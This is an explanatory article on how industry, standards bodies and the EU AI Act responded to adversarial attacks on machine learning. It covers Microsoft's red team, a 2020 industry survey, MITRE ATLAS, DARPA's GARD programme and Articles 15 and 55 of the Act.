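Microsoft formally established its AI Red Team in 2018, a year after the stop-sign experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it grew out of the company's existing red teams and at first looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to evade conventional machine-learning models. They mention no particular attack in describing its founding, so the timing is the only evidence linking it to the glasses or the stop sign. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

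Other companies were slower. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 10 of them cybersecurity firms. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 had no adequate tools for securing their machine-learning systems (the paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28). Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, more worried about ordinary malware and fraudulent emails, said the subject "looks futuristic". Many security staff assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected their models.

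The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from the model | 4 |
| A hidden backdoor in the model | 4 |
| Finding out whose data the model trained on | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples on physical objects | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse. They add that few of the organisations had cars, drones or other physical products. The sample was small and mostly American and European, with no start-ups, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that altered stop signs drove industry's concern.

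Later research suggests that such attacks remained fairly rare. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a questionnaire study, concludes that incidents involving attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. It also cites 15 earlier interviews that provided evidence of rudimentary attacks on deployed AI.

### From a survey to MITRE ATLAS

Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, a database in which the American non-profit MITRE records the methods of real hackers. Researchers would register each new attack they published, so that security staff could look it up alongside conventional ones.

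In October 2020, eight months after the survey, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with companies including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. Microsoft's announcement cited the survey's figures. MITRE renamed the catalogue ATLAS in 2021. It groups attacks by stage, such as gaining access to a model or evading a defence, and includes case studies such as the Cylance bypass. AVID, a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, also classifies that bypass as an adversarial example. Microsoft's testers now label their attacks with ATLAS codes.

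ATLAS is voluntary. Its list of countermeasures has included "model hardening", with adversarial training and network distillation as examples. Adversarial training held up, but Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2016 that distillation gave little protection, so a developer who relied on the list alone could choose the weaker defence.

### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019, and in 2020 it chose Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology to lead one of the teams. DARPA said existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance but failed against others. It wanted defences that worked against many kinds of attack at once, which adversarial training with a single perturbation budget does not provide.

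GARD's most visible products are testing tools. In 2021 its researchers released Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks on defended models, along with training material and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches placed in real outdoor scenes to fool object detectors. The programme also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the three packages that CERT/CC had recommended in 2019. GARD continued the work on physical attacks, and it funded research but placed no obligations on companies.

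### Guidance from standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the most detailed official discussion of adversarial training. Its report NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is a voluntary guide to terms, attacks and countermeasures. The 2025 edition identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence that have held up best against evasion attacks. It also warns that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and requires more computation.

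The early demonstrations clearly influenced this document, which describes both the printed glasses and the stop-sign stickers. The sceptics also contributed to it, through Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote both this document and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

The European standards body ETSI published a report on mitigation strategies in 2021 that surveys defences, including adversarial training, without setting requirements. Its technical specification TS 104 223, from April 2025, requires developers to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks and to test their security before release. Its requirements are grouped under 13 principles that follow a British government code of practice. ETSI has since turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, and developers can choose which defences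 to use.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have concentrated on assessing neural networks rather than training them. Their technical report 24029-1 (2021) surveys ways to assess robustness, and their standard 24029-2 (2023) explains how to do so with formal methods, which seek mathematical proofs. Both documents are voluntary. An assessment based on proofs could be a problem for adversarially trained networks because, as De Palma found, verifiers can seldom prove that these networks are robust.

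### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the first of these texts with the force of law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and "adversarial examples", which the article describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

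The article does not mention adversarial training or set a perturbation budget, test or minimum robust accuracy. The words "appropriate" and "where appropriate" leave those decisions to later standards and regulators. Providers who break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for large companies the higher figure applies.

None of this applied yet in December 2026. Article 15 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, only days before the original deadline. These are the new dates:

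| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety laws already regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the first date, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives both. Danish Standards explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The provisions that did start on 2 December 2026 cover newly prohibited practices and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

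Even then, Article 15 will cover few of the systems in the famous demonstrations. The high-risk list includes face recognition that picks people out of a crowd, but not systems that only confirm a user's identity, such as face unlock on a phone. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly, although lawmakers must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. The Act doesn't treat software used purely for cybersecurity, such as an antivirus program, as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

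That makes it harder to argue that the demonstrations led to the law. The Act takes the term "adversarial examples" from the research that Szegedy and colleagues began, so its drafters clearly knew of the problem. But the article cites no experiment, and it lists adversarial examples alongside poisoning and other attacks that have separate histories.

A related duty, in Article 55 of the Act, has already been in force since August 2025. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic must therefore by law attack their own largest models, but they can choose how to defend them.
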